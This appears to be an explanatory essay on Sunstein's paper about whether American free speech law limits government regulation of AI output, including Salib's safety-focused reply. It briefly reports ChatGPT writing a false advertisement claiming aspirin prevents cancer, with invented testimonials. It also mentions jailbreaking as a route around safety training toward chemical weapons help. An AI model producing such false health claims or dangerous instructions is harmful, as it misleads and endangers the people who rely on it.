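# Cass Sunstein on the First Amendment and the regulation of AI output

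## How American free speech law sorts restrictions, and where Sunstein's paper came from

*Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* (2024), by Cass Sunstein, is a law review paper about how far American government may restrict AI output, meaning the text, images or sound that a generative AI system produces. Sunstein argues that the systems have no free speech rights but that the people who build them, use them or read their output do, so many restrictions on AI output would still violate the Constitution. Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, also wrote *Democracy and the Problem of Free Speech* (1993) and *Liars* (2021). In the AI paper, he refers readers to *Liars* for more on when government may punish falsehoods and on deepfakes (realistic fabricated or altered video, images or audio of a person).

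The paper mostly applies rules that courts worked out for human speakers, and the argument is hard to follow without them.

### Whom the First Amendment binds, and what it leaves out

The First Amendment forbids Congress to make any law "abridging the freedom of speech", and courts hold states, cities, public universities and individual officials to the same limit. It does not bind private companies. OpenAI may train ChatGPT to refuse questions about an election, just as a newspaper may turn down a letter, without violating anyone's First Amendment rights. A statute that ordered the refusal would have to satisfy the First Amendment. The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024), a guide for members of Congress, explains that officials also may not evade the limit by pressing a private company to silence someone else. "Speech" includes photographs, films, video games, publishing,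 and the editorial work of selecting and arranging other people's words.

The Supreme Court recognises a short list of categories of speech that government may punish because of their content, including fraud, defamation (libel, when written), true threats, obscenity, child pornography and criminal solicitation. Lawyers call this unprotected speech. Falsehood in general is not on the list, so the law can punish a fraudulent sales pitch or a libel, but not every lie.

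Legislatures cannot add new categories of unprotected speech at will. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), Colorado in effect asked the Supreme Court to recognize one for speech by health professionals that the state considers substandard care. The Court refused because there was no long tradition of regulating such speech. A legislature that declared AI output unprotected simply because it was new and dangerous would face the same objection.

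Government may not favour one side of a debate, even when it restricts unprotected speech. The city of St. Paul punished "fighting words", insults likely to provoke violence, but only if they concerned race, colour, creed, religion or gender. The Supreme Court struck the law down in 1992, although fighting words as a class have no protection. By the same logic, a state may punish a chatbot's user for spreading libel, but it could not punish only libels of the governor's party.

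### Viewpoint, content and neutral rules

Where speech is protected, a court looks at how the law picks out what it forbids. Yard signs make a convenient example.

Suppose a city bans signs that criticise the mayor but allows signs that praise the mayor. This is a viewpoint-based restriction, because it silences one side of a subject. Such laws are almost always invalid. Courts sometimes strike them down without applying any further test, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Free Speech* (2023). The government may still take sides when it speaks for itself.

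The Court restated the rule in *Chiles*. Colorado had barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, while allowing them to support a minor's gender transition. The justices held, by eight votes to one, that the law discriminated by viewpoint as applied to a counsellor who only talks with clients. They sent the case back for the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny, the hardest of the ordinary tests for a law to pass, instead of striking the law down themselves. Howe (2026), in *Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado's ban*, read the opinion as a strong hint that the law would fail.

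Now suppose the city forbids all yard signs about the mayor, friendly or hostile. The rule takes no side, but it still depends on what the sign says, so it is a content-based restriction. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to such restrictions. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive means would achieve it. Courts have accepted both national security and the protection of children as compelling interests. Laws more often fail the second requirement, since a challenger can usually point to a narrower rule. One of the few laws to pass is Tennessee's ban on campaigning within 100 feet of a polling place, which the Court upheld in 1992, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia.

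The rule that strict scrutiny applies to every content-based law is less settled than the textbook statement suggests. Justice Elena Kagan joined the majority in *Chiles* but wrote a separate opinion, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Kagan's Arguments for "Relaxing Our Guard"* (2026) reproduces at length. Kagan wrote that the question would have been harder if Colorado's law had been content-based but viewpoint-neutral. In her view, courts should apply the strictest test where there is a realistic possibility that the government is suppressing ideas, and a ban on a whole topic of public debate can raise that suspicion even when it takes no side. Where the risk is negligible, courts may apply a less strict test. Only Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined the opinion, so it is not the rule. It still matters for AI because many conceivable chatbot laws would be content-based but viewpoint-neutral.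 A ban on chatbots recommending drug doses, for example, would restrict content without taking a side in any political argument.

If the city instead forbids any yard sign more than four feet tall, the restriction is content-neutral because it applies regardless of the sign's message. Limits on the time, place or manner of speech are the standard example. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to these restrictions, which means the law must serve a significant interest, must not burden substantially more speech than necessary, and must leave people other good ways to communicate the message. The Supreme Court applied this test when it upheld a city's control over the volume of concerts at a park bandshell. The government wins more often in these cases, but it still has to show that the problem is real and not merely conjectural. That could be difficult for a law aimed at harms that AI has not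 yet caused.

Because the class a restriction falls into so often decides the case, much litigation is about which class applies. The Court found one town's sign code content-based because it treated "political" signs worse than "ideological" ones. It found another city's code neutral because it singled out signs that advertised something located elsewhere. Inspectors had to read the signs in both places, but the result depended on whether the rule was based on a sign's message or its location. The government's motive also matters. In 1990 the Court threw out a prosecution under a federal flag-burning statute that didn't mention any message, because Congress's purpose was to protect the flag's symbolic value.

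A federal appeals court took a similar approach to software in 2022. It assumed that computer code is speech but upheld a ban on distributing tools that break copyright locks, because the ban concerned what the code does rather than what it expresses. Lawmakers who want to regulate AI systems have an obvious interest in that distinction, but it is harder to draw for a chatbot, whose function is largely to produce expression.

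A restriction on truthful advertising usually faces only intermediate scrutiny, even though it is content-based, and misleading advertising gets no protection.

### Laws that make people speak

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. A public school, for example, cannot make a pupil recite the Pledge of Allegiance. The law of compelled disclosure covers any legal duty to state something, even a factual label saying that AI made a picture. Because such a duty changes what the speaker says, courts usually treat it as content-based and start with strict scrutiny.

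Courts often treat commercial disclosure requirements more leniently. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements, a requirement will probably stand if it demands only factual and uncontroversial information about the company's own product or service, is reasonably related to an adequate purpose such as preventing deception, and is not unduly burdensome. Courts disagree about how far this test extends beyond misleading advertising. According to the Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Limitations on Disclosure Requirements* (2023), most courts that have considered the question also apply it to product labels and to purposes other than preventing deception. Sunstein's paper does not analyse compelled disclosure, so applying its framework to AI labels goes beyond what the paper covers.

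### Why AI output is a puzzle

American law protects listeners as well as speakers, by recognising a right to receive information and ideas, known as listeners' rights. If the government blocks a foreign pamphlet, the would-be reader may have a complaint even if the author has none. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the advocacy group TechFreedom, states this right in its broadest form, that Americans may encounter ideas "regardless of source" and judge for themselves. Whether the right extends that far is one of the main disputes about AI output.

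When a user asks a chatbot for the case against a tariff, the answer reads like a newspaper column. If a columnist had written it, a law forbidding it would have almost no chance of surviving in court. But the user only typed a question, the company trained the model without foreseeing this particular answer, and the system that wrote the answer has no rights.

Scholars disagree about who, if anyone, is speaking when an AI produces output. Salib (2024), in the *Washington University Law Review*, sets out the candidates before rejecting the premise that AI output is protected speech at all. Toni Massaro and Helen Norton argue that nothing in existing law rules out rights for a sufficiently complex AI system. Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo assign the speech to the programmers. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson think it will often be the speech of the system's creators. The answer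 matters because, if no person's rights are at stake, a government could forbid chatbots to criticise it, and the rules about yard signs would not apply.

### From a 2023 draft to a 2024 Foreword

Sunstein wrote the first version of the paper in late April 2023, about five months after ChatGPT's release, and posted it on SSRN, a repository where scholars share drafts. FIRE, a free speech advocacy group, lists it under April 28, while Salib's article, *AI outputs are not protected speech*, cites a version dated April 27.

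The paper still includes Sunstein's exchanges with ChatGPT from that week. On April 25, Sunstein asked it to libel someone, and it refused, citing its programming and ethical principles. The next day Sunstein asked, "for fun", for a false advertisement saying that aspirin prevents cancer. ChatGPT wrote one, with invented testimonials from a Susan in Chicago and a John in New York. On April 27 it declined to make the same claim for chocolate brownies but wrote a second aspirin advertisement. The refusals raise no First Amendment question because they followed from OpenAI's own choices, but a law requiring them might raise one.

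The other occasion for Sunstein's paper was a set of draft rules for generative AI that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had just published. The New York Times reported on them on April 24 in *China Says Chatbots Must Toe the Party Line* (2023). Sunstein opens with the rules as a vivid case of government control and lists six requirements. Companies would have to reflect "socialist core values", publish nothing that undermines national unity or state power, respect intellectual property, avoid falsehoods, offer no prohibited accounts of history and make no negative statements about the nation's leaders.

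The draft does not expressly ban the last two items, criticism of leaders and forbidden history. Article 4, as translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, forbids subversion of state power, harm to national unity, false information and anything that may upset the economic or social order, among other things. The Times had mentioned the two items as examples of censorship rules that already applied to websites and apps, and that chatbots would now also have to obey. Sunstein's list mixes these existing rules with the draft's own. This makes little difference to his argument, since a ban on harming national unity is viewpoint-based by any American standard, but the paper is not a reliable source for what the Chinese draft said.

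Under American law, the draft's clauses would fall into nearly every category described above, though Sunstein does not go through them one by one. The duty to reflect socialist core values is viewpoint-based. The ban on sexual material is content-based and covers some obscenity, which is unprotected. The intellectual property clause mostly concerns unprotected speech, and Article 16, which requires providers to mark generated images and video, is compelled disclosure. Much of the draft therefore has lawful American counterparts, and the political clauses are what set it apart.

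Chinese authorities were already enforcing such limits before the draft appeared. In February 2023, they shut down an early chatbot called ChatYuan, days after media reports that its answers departed from the party line. It had called Russia's war in Ukraine a "war of aggression". Regulators issued an updated version of the rules in July, with the approval of seven other agencies (Fortune, 2023), but Sunstein's published text discusses only the April draft.

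In the fall of 2023, Sunstein presented the argument as the keynote at the *George Washington Law Review*'s symposium on legally disruptive technologies. According to Davidson's summary in *Symposium 2023*, he used the libel and aspirin prompts to raise the question of who is speaking, and he urged policymakers to strengthen safeguards against harm to people, a more direct appeal than any in the published paper.

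A short version, *Does Artificial Intelligence Have the Right to Freedom of Speech?*, followed in the *Network Law Review* in winter 2024. Sunstein addresses it to readers in any country that values free speech, so he replaces "the First Amendment" with "free speech principles", and one of his imagined laws protects a prime minister. He leaves out the separate treatment of content-based and content-neutral rules. The replacement wording also appears in a quotation from the Supreme Court, which had written of the purpose of "the First Amendment".

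The full paper came out in December 2024 as the Foreword to an issue of the *George Washington Law Review* (92 Geo. Wash. L. Rev. 1207). It is 22 pages long and is the version to cite. Sunstein added newer references but kept the ChatGPT answers from April 2023. He warned that things were changing fast but hoped that the First Amendment principles would stay mostly stable. He works within current doctrine. In a footnote, he leaves open what judges would do if they started instead from the original meaning of the First Amendment, whose drafters could not have anticipated the technology.

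## Sunstein's argument: who holds the rights and which rules survive

Sunstein treats AI as mostly a new setting for old rules. He calls this "the law of the horse", a phrase that Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, made famous at a conference on internet law. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, Easterbrook (1996) explained that many cases involve people selling horses, racing them or being kicked by them. But a student who read every case about horse kicks would still know little about the law of injuries, and would do better to study the general rules. Easterbrook thought the same was true of computer networks. Sunstein credits the phrase to Gerhard Casper, a former dean of the University of Chicago's law school. Easterbrook traces it back to the commercial lawyer Karl Llewellyn, who used it for the rules on one-off sales between amateurs.

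Sunstein relies on the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) to extend the idea to free speech. California had banned the sale or rental of violent video games to minors, with fines of up to $1,000. The state conceded that the First Amendment covers video games. The Court agreed, adding that the basic principles of free speech "do not vary" when a new medium appears, and it struck down the law under strict scrutiny. Sunstein is a little less confident than the Court, asking in a footnote how anyone knows that the principles should stay the same for a new medium.

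### Unprotected speech, and who pays for it

Sunstein begins with a point he calls obvious. If the First Amendment does not protect something when a person says it, it does not protect it when an AI system produces it. His examples include libel, child pornography, bribery, extortion and copyright infringement. He writes that a law requiring developers to keep their systems from spreading these things "might well" raise no constitutional problem, even for a company that had already tried hard to prevent it. In his short version for the *Network Law Review*, he says more firmly that "there should be no problem".

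In a footnote about drafting, the full paper discusses a law that simply prohibits generative AI from producing any unprotected speech. Sunstein thinks such a criminal law might be too vague to stand, because people would have to master all of First Amendment doctrine to know what it forbade. A legislature would be safer naming specific categories, such as libel or false advertising. Other laws might reach too much protected speech or require something engineers would find very hard to deliver, which would raise new questions. The unprotected category of child pornography also excludes virtual child pornography, because the Supreme Court held in 2002 that the First Amendment protects it. Sunstein suggests that current technology may be a reason to reconsider that decision.

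It is harder to say who may be punished. Sunstein imagines a man called Jones who asks ChatGPT for a libellous statement about his neighbour and gets one. If Jones keeps it to himself, nobody has been libelled. If he posts it on social media, he is in the same position as a journalist who republishes another journalist's libel, and a court would ask whether he knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true.

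Those questions come from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), which set the standard for libels of public officials. Sunstein explained in *Falsehoods and the First Amendment* (2020) that later cases extended that standard to celebrities but let ordinary people recover if they prove negligence, a lack of proper care. Jones's neighbour is presumably an ordinary person, so Jones could lose even if he honestly believed what ChatGPT wrote. He would also find it difficult to claim that he believed it, because he asked for a libel.

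The aspirin advertisement shows why the type of speech matters too. Sunstein printed it in a law review, which is not commercial advertising. A pharmacy that used the same text to sell pills would have no more protection than if its own copywriter had invented the cancer claim. OpenAI's position is less clear, and Sunstein does not work it out. He says only that when the people behind a system did not know it would produce unprotected material, a court would need to know why the speech is unprotected, exactly what those people did, and perhaps whether they were reckless or negligent.

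He then considers cases with no human user. Algorithms already post advertisements and replies online with little supervision, and if what they post is unprotected, a court may order the posting to stop. (Sunstein assumes the court has already decided that the speech is unprotected. An order issued before that decision would be a prior restraint, which courts treat with special suspicion.) His most extreme example is a talking robot that was built by another talking robot and says things no human wanted it to say. A court can require the people who made the system to stop it if they can, and if they can't, officials can stop it themselves. Damages are a separate matter, closer to a manufacturer's liability for a defective product. They also depend on what some person did or knew, whereas an order to stop depends only on the speech being unprotected.

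### Three ways to protect criticism of the president

Sunstein finds it hard to see why AI itself would have First Amendment rights. Toasters, blankets and mobile phones have none, and neither do animals that can communicate. The only case he could find on the point concerned Blackie the Talking Cat, whose owners objected to needing a business licence. A federal appeals court observed in a footnote that Blackie was not a "person" under the Bill of Rights. Sunstein acknowledges that an AI with human characteristics, perhaps including emotions, would make the question harder, but he leaves that possibility aside.

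A rule about AI can still violate people's rights. Sunstein reads *Brown* to mean that a video game has no rights but the people who make or play it do. This reading is sensible, though the Court did not state it explicitly. California had conceded that video games qualify for First Amendment protection, and the challengers were trade groups for the game and software industries, so the Court did not need to decide whether players had rights of their own.

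Sunstein's main test case is a law that forbids AI to make or spread negative statements about the president. It allows praise, and truth is no defence. If a person wrote the statements, the law would plainly be invalid as a viewpoint-based restriction. Sunstein thinks it equally invalid when someone prompts a chatbot and uses the answer, because AI is then "the person's instrument". The harder case is a law with the wording "No bot may speak ill of the president", applied to a system that posts without human direction. Sunstein calls it "an abhorrent conclusion" that government could regulate such speech however it likes, since AI is an increasingly important source of speech. Sunstein starts from that judgment and looks for a legal theory to support it.

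Sunstein argues that a First Amendment violation has to violate somebody's rights. He therefore rejects the argument that a law suppressing one viewpoint might violate the Amendment whoever is speaking, since the text does not say that the speaker must be human. He draws a comparison with a congressional resolution denouncing the horrors of socialism, which takes a side but does not stop anyone from speaking.

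Another possibility is that the law violates the rights of the people who make or use AI. Sunstein thinks this is true in many ordinary cases. A film-maker who generates images for a film is a speaker, and so is someone who uses a chatbot to draft a letter. An AI company may also be a speaker, much as Facebook might be, and corporations have the same protection as individuals against viewpoint-based rules. But the argument is weaker for more independent systems. Sunstein writes that if the government silenced Frankenstein's monster, it probably would not violate Dr. Frankenstein's rights.

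The remaining possible rights holders are the people who would read or hear the output. Listeners' rights do not depend on how independent the system is, so they cover the case that the other theories do not. Sunstein therefore relies mainly on these rights and on one Supreme Court decision from 1972.

### The Belgian Marxist

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972) concerned Ernest Mandel, a Belgian journalist who edited a socialist weekly and called himself "a revolutionary Marxist". In 1969 Stanford's graduate students invited him to a conference on technology and the Third World, and invitations from other universities followed. A 1952 immigration law barred entry to any foreigner who advocated the doctrines of world communism, unless the Attorney General granted a waiver. Mandel had entered on waivers in 1962 and 1968, apparently without knowing he needed them.

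This time the State Department recommended a waiver, but the immigration service, acting for the Attorney General, refused. It accused Mandel of a "flagrant abuse" of his 1968 visit. According to the record, he had spoken at more universities than his visa application listed. He had also addressed a reception where others later auctioned posters to raise money for the legal defence of French student protesters. Mandel gave his New York talk by transatlantic telephone instead.

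Mandel and eight American professors sued. They conceded that Mandel, a foreigner outside the country, had no constitutional right to enter. They based their case on the professors' wish to hear him and debate him in person. A three-judge trial court ruled for them, with one judge dissenting.

The Supreme Court accepted that the professors had First Amendment rights at stake. The government had argued that it was only controlling travel and the professors could read Mandel's books or telephone him. The justices were unwilling to say that these alternatives extinguished the professors' interest, because face-to-face debate may have qualities of its own. But the government still won by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that Congress has almost complete power over the admission of foreigners, and that judges should not have to weigh the size of each visitor's audience or the merit of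 his ideas. When the Attorney General refuses a waiver for a "facially legitimate and bona fide" reason, courts will not question that reason or balance it against the audience's rights. The Court left open what would happen if the government gave no reason.

Sunstein treats the recognition of the professors' rights in *Mandel* as the general principle and the government's victory as an exception for immigration. The government won even though the law was openly viewpoint-based, but he gives two reasons for discounting that result. He says that the case came before the modern doctrine against viewpoint discrimination, and that the power to exclude foreigners is "distinctive, even unique" because it involves national sovereignty.

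The point about timing is weak because Sunstein himself quotes *Police Department v. Mosley*, decided the same year as *Mandel*, for the principle that government may not restrict expression because of its message. The point about sovereignty is much stronger, since the *Mandel* majority relied on a long line of immigration cases.

The opinion also helps Sunstein in a way he does not mention. He attributes to the Court the view that First Amendment rights "could not override" a complete ban on admitting communists, but the Court was reporting what the professors' lawyers had conceded. The justices therefore did not have to decide whether listeners' rights could defeat such a ban.

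The argument still has a gap. Sunstein concludes from *Mandel* that any restriction on speech, even by an entity without rights, "must be adequately justified" if people want to hear it. In *Mandel* itself, one bona fide reason was enough. To show that a ban on AI criticism of the president is invalid, he also needs the premise that, outside immigration, listeners have the same protection against viewpoint discrimination as speakers. He assumes this more than he argues for it, and Salib, in *AI outputs are not protected speech*, reads *Mandel* as evidence that listeners' rights are weak on their own.

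*Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) would have given Sunstein better support than *Mandel*. The Supreme Court cited *Lamont* in *Mandel*, but Sunstein does not cite it. In *Lamont*, the Court struck down a law that let the government hold "communist political propaganda" mailed from abroad unless the addressee asked for it in writing. The law singled out one political viewpoint, and the Court relied on the rights of the American addressees. Davidson calls *Mandel* the "star case" of Sunstein's 2023 keynote, but the short version of Sunstein's paper does not mention that the government won it.

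*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), a case about government pressure on social media companies, limits who can bring such a claim. The Supreme Court held that listeners can sue over censorship only if they have a "concrete, specific connection to the speaker". The digital rights group EFF criticised the decision for narrowing the right to listen. The case-summary site Midpage lists *Mandel* as the authority for the limit. Sunstein's paper came out some months later but does not discuss *Murthy*, and he says that standing (who may sue) is not his topic. A person who uses a chatbot every day could probably show the necessary connection, but someone who only might have come across a bot's posts would have more trouble.

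Sunstein has his own version of this limit. He says the ban on criticism is unconstitutional so long as Americans are "relevantly engaged" with the AI, and adds in a footnote that the vagueness is intentional. He tests the idea on the Magic Eight Ball, a toy that gives stock answers when shaken. He accepts that, by his reasoning, it would be unconstitutional even for a legislature to require the toy to answer yes whenever someone asked whether the president had made the right decision.

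### How settled is the point?

Sunstein calls the ban on AI criticism of the president "plainly unconstitutional" in the body of the paper and says the lesson of *Mandel* is clear, but he writes in the abstract that it "remains an unanswered question" whether the First Amendment protects people who want to read or hear something from AI. The two statements are consistent if the abstract describes what the Supreme Court has decided and the body gives Sunstein's own view of what follows from its cases. But then "plainly" is too strong, because Sunstein himself notes that the right to receive information has developed little since the late 1980s. The most helpful recent passage he found, from 2017, speaks of places where people can "speak and listen", and he notes that the "and" may matter.

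Sunstein ends the paper by calling it "clear and fundamental" that if AI "is operating on its own, it can be stopped". The sentences just before this one are about AI speech that is unprotected and that nobody deliberately caused. In that context, he is repeating his earlier point that a court can issue an injunction to stop a bot from spreading libel even when no person is at fault. He is not giving officials a general power over autonomous systems. Read alone, the sentence would let the government shut down an independent bot for criticising the president, a result he had called abhorrent.

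### Sorting the rules

Once people's rights are at stake, the ordinary First Amendment classes of restriction apply. The table lists Sunstein's examples. Where he names only the class of a restriction, that class determines the test, but the result is open.

| Rule | Class | Test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI may not criticise the president | Viewpoint-based | Almost automatic invalidity | Invalid |
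| AI may not discuss foreign policy | Content-based | Strict scrutiny | Presumptively invalid |
| A public university bans language models in exams and papers | Content-neutral | Intermediate scrutiny | "Surely" valid |
| No use of a language model that breaks general privacy law | Content-neutral | Intermediate scrutiny | Probably valid |
| People may use AI only from 9:00 to 9:15 PM | Content-neutral | Intermediate scrutiny | Invalid |
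| A flat ban on certain kinds of AI | Content-neutral | Intermediate scrutiny | Sunstein names only the class |
| A general or selective pause | Content-neutral | Intermediate scrutiny | Sunstein names only the class |
| A ban on making deepfakes | "Best treated as" content-neutral | Intermediate scrutiny | Sunstein names only the class |

Sunstein first asks about the motive for the foreign policy rule, citing a 1996 article Kagan wrote before joining the Court. If lawmakers banned the whole subject to suppress criticism of current policy, he would treat the rule as viewpoint-based. If the motive was neutral, strict scrutiny would still apply, and the rule would probably fail. It makes little difference that a machine produced the words, because the listeners are the same people.

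Sunstein admits that content-neutral rules for AI are harder to imagine, since most restrictions would depend on what the system produces. His easy examples depend on how good the reason for the rule is and how much AI use it still allows. The privacy condition serves an important goal, and he cites Italy in a footnote, where the privacy regulator had banned ChatGPT a few weeks before he wrote the first draft. A fifteen-minute window serves no evident purpose and leaves people almost no chance to use AI.

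Bans and pauses matter more for policy, but Sunstein does not say whether they would survive. Under his test, much would depend on how the law defined its target. A pause on systems that answer political questions would be content-based, while a pause on systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power would apply regardless of what they say. Even a content-neutral ban would have to leave people other good ways to communicate, which would be easier to show for a ban on one risky type of system than for a ban on every chatbot.

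Sunstein classifies a ban on deepfakes as content-neutral because it depends on how someone made the video, not on its content. This is the least convincing of his classifications. He concedes that the label is "not entirely straightforward", because an official has to look at a video to know whether it is a deepfake.

Sunstein's *Falsehoods and the First Amendment* (2020) took a different approach, treating deepfakes as a kind of falsehood under *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). In that case, which involved a man who lied about receiving the Medal of Honor, the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects even intentional lies, at least when they do no serious harm. Sunstein argued that government should still have authority to control deepfakes. He proposed allowing a ban only when the fakery is neither reasonably obvious nor prominently disclosed, and the video threatens serious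 embarrassment or damage to someone's reputation.

A law written to those conditions would depend on what the video shows, which makes it content-based by the usual definition. It would cover a fake of a candidate endorsing Hitler but not one of a member of Congress playing golf like a professional. A flat ban on producing deepfakes is easier to call content-neutral, but it would also cover a fake of the Beatles playing Taylor Swift songs, which Sunstein thinks the First Amendment should protect. His 2024 label therefore does not fit the narrower law he recommended in 2020. The election laws that states have passed look more like the narrow kind. *The Right to Lie with AI?* (Stewart and Littau, 2026) reviewed 20 states' laws against false images and recordings of candidates, starting from the strong protection that *Alvarez* gives to false political speech.

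## Critics who would protect AI output less, and critics who would protect it more

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston and an adviser to the Center for AI Safety, wrote the fullest direct reply to Sunstein. In *AI outputs are not protected speech*, Salib responds to Sunstein's April 2023 draft and presents him mainly as arguing that AI output is the user's speech. Sunstein does argue this, but he relies more on listeners' rights, so their positions are closer than Salib's introduction suggests.

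Salib's main concern is safety law. He expects AI models to help people build biological weapons or break into vital computer systems, and he thinks no law can prevent this without restricting what the models produce. The rules by which a model answers come from training rather than from engineers, and nobody can read them well enough to check them. A regulator therefore cannot simply require safe code, and has to test the answers and attach consequences to the dangerous ones. If those answers are protected speech, such laws face the hardest tests in First Amendment law.

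### Whose words are they?

Salib sees the user of a chatbot as a listener. He asked GPT-4 for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo, and the poem mentioned cream, which the traditional recipe leaves out. If Amber had asked her friend Betty for the poem and Betty had written the same lines, the mistake would be Betty's, and Amber would be a listener, like the chatbot's user. Adding detail to the prompt changes little, because the user still does not know what the poem will say and may disagree with it.

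If Amber then chants the haiku in the street, she makes it her own speech. Salib accepts that a person who posts a chatbot's slogan is speaking in the same way. But he separates adopting output from producing it, so a law could stop a model from generating something without punishing anyone who repeats it. He compares this to punishing an official who leaks secrets, which the government may do even though newspapers lose stories they would have had a right to print. The comparison is imperfect because the official breaks a duty of secrecy, and a model that explains something from a public textbook does not.

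The separation also fits some uses better than others. Someone who asks a factual question is plainly listening, but a film-maker who generates two hundred images and keeps one is making choices throughout. A ban on generating the images could stop the film just as a ban on showing them could. Salib makes an exception for a user who tells a model to repeat a text word for word. He suggests that safety laws do not restrict this, because the user already has the text.

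Salib does not think the model's makers are speaking either. The designer of *Papers, Please*, a video game in which the player works as a border agent in a totalitarian state, built the game to express a view about totalitarianism. The makers of a language model, by contrast, want a system that can produce almost any idea on any subject. GPT-4 can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, but probably nobody at OpenAI wished to express a view on them. Companies do train models to be civil and harmless, but Salib likens this to raising a child. If a mother teaches her daughter to be kind and the girl says she loves Aunt Jennifer, the mother has not said so herself.

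Corporations have speech rights so that people do not lose theirs by organising as a company. Salib therefore concludes that an AI company has no speech rights of its own in output that is not the speech of any of its people.

That leaves two weaker kinds of protection. AI output may be like the speech of someone without First Amendment rights, which Americans still have an interest in hearing, or it may be a tool for speech, like a loudspeaker or a word processor. Rules about tools get intermediate scrutiny. Relying on *Mandel*, Salib argues that rules affecting only listeners get even more lenient scrutiny.

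### Is the right to listen weak on its own?

Sunstein attributes the government's victory in *Mandel* to its special power to exclude foreigners. Salib thinks the government won because Mandel, a foreigner abroad, had no First Amendment rights, which left only his audience's interest to consider. He cites two other Supreme Court cases as evidence.

In *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), also an immigration case, the government wanted to deport a foreign union organiser who had published communist literature. The Court ruled against the government and wrote that foreigners living in the United States have freedom of speech. Salib reasons that if immigration explained *Mandel*, the government should have won easily here too.

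But the two cases differ in more than the speaker's rights. Bridges already lived in the country, whereas Mandel was asking to come in, and the *Mandel* majority relied on Congress's power over admission. Mandel had no rights because he was abroad, so comparing the cases cannot show which of these facts decided the outcome. Salib acknowledges in a footnote that the Court in *Bridges* was formally interpreting the deportation statute, in a way that avoided a constitutional problem.

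*Pell v. Procunier* (1974) is better evidence because it doesn't involve immigration. California let prison officials refuse journalists face-to-face interviews with particular prisoners. The Court held that the prisoners had no right to such interviews. It also rejected the journalists' challenge, because press attention had turned some prisoners into public figures whose influence caused disciplinary problems. The justices did not require the state to show a compelling interest or narrow tailoring. But prison is another unusual setting, the rule took no side in any debate, and prisoners could still send letters, a right the Court protected the same year. *Pell* supports the modest claim that listeners can lose a challenge to a neutral rule that leaves other channels open.

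*Lamont v. Postmaster General* is harder for Salib to explain. The publishers of the *Peking Review* were in China and, by Salib's own reasoning, had no First Amendment rights. Yet the American who wanted the magazine won his case, even though he only had to return a postcard to get it. Barthold lists *Lamont* among his main authorities and leaves out *Mandel*, which he calls "a wash".

In a footnote, Salib reads *Lamont* as a case about privacy and compelled speech, because the law made readers identify themselves to the government, by postcard, as people who wanted communist propaganda. That explains why the postcard requirement was objectionable, but the Court still relied on the addressee's rights, which a flat ban would have burdened more.

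*Lamont* is therefore good authority that listeners can defeat a viewpoint-based rule even when the speaker has no rights, but it is weaker authority against a viewpoint-neutral rule. Most of the other cases on Barthold's list do not supply the missing authority, because they also involved speakers with rights, such as a Jehovah's Witness handing out leaflets and a union leader addressing oil workers. Salib argues that courts protect listeners strongly in such cases because a speaker's right would mean little if the government could stop everyone from hearing the speech.

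Salib concedes that *Pell* upheld no viewpoint-based rule, and that immigration and national security may explain the result in *Mandel*. He doubts that government could ban AI output merely because its views are odious. He thinks legislators worried about racist output would do better to ban all threats and fighting words. So he might well agree with Sunstein that a ban on AI criticism of the president is invalid. Their disagreement matters more for laws that restrict content without favoring a viewpoint.

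### A law against chemical weapons instructions

Suppose Congress forbade AI models to give instructions for making chemical weapons. Sunstein does not discuss such a law, so his side of the comparison is an inference from his categories. Some of the output might be unprotected, for example if a court treated help for a would-be poisoner as part of a crime. But the ban would also affect students and novelists. As applied to them, the ban depends on what the model says but takes no political side, so it is content-based and strict scrutiny applies. Preventing chemical attacks is almost certainly a compelling interest, but the government would have more trouble showing that the law is narrow enough.

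Salib thinks that a ban limited to the deadliest substances, such as the nerve agent VX, might survive strict scrutiny but would not work. Users can often get around a model's safety training with clever prompts, known as jailbreaking, so a model that explains how to make tear gas or rat poison during testing may explain something much worse after release. Salib wants the law to treat the milder answers as a warning sign and respond to them too, but a court applying strict scrutiny might find that too broad.

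The test for speech that incites violence, from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), suits the problem even less. Under that test, speech loses protection only if the speaker meant to bring about imminent lawless action. A court may be unable to find that intention in a model, and testing before release is supposed to catch dangers well before they are imminent.

Salib also doubts Sunstein's view that government can easily regulate AI output in the unprotected categories, because libel and threats require proof of someone's state of mind. Sunstein's distinction between damages and orders to stop is a partial answer, since an order does not require proof of fault. But when a public official sues for libel, the speaker's state of mind is part of what makes the statement unprotected.

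Under Salib's approach, the wider chemical weapons law should survive. If the output is like a foreigner's speech, the government needs only a legitimate and genuine reason, and preventing mass poisoning is one. If the output is a tool, intermediate scrutiny applies, so lawmakers should target material help with especially dangerous compounds rather than chemistry in general.

Salib supports the tools theory with *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), in which the Supreme Court upheld a zoning rule that confined adult cinemas to certain parts of a city. Officials had to know what a cinema showed before they could apply the rule, but the Court did not use strict scrutiny because the rule's purpose was to prevent crime. The analogy is not close, because people in Renton could still see the films across town, while a ban on a model's answer removes the answer itself. Salib replies that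 people would keep all their other tools for speaking, including AI for nearly everything else.

Legislators could try to avoid strict scrutiny with a content-neutral ban or pause, though Sunstein leaves open whether the First Amendment would allow one. But a pause on all the largest models would block far more harmless output than a ban on nerve agent recipes.

A rule that holds back any model that fails a chemical weapons test is harder to classify. It works like a pause, but whether it applies depends on the model's output, so it is probably content-based under Sunstein's scheme. It might still be constitutional under Justice Kagan's more flexible approach in *Chiles*, since the risk that the government is suppressing ideas seems small.

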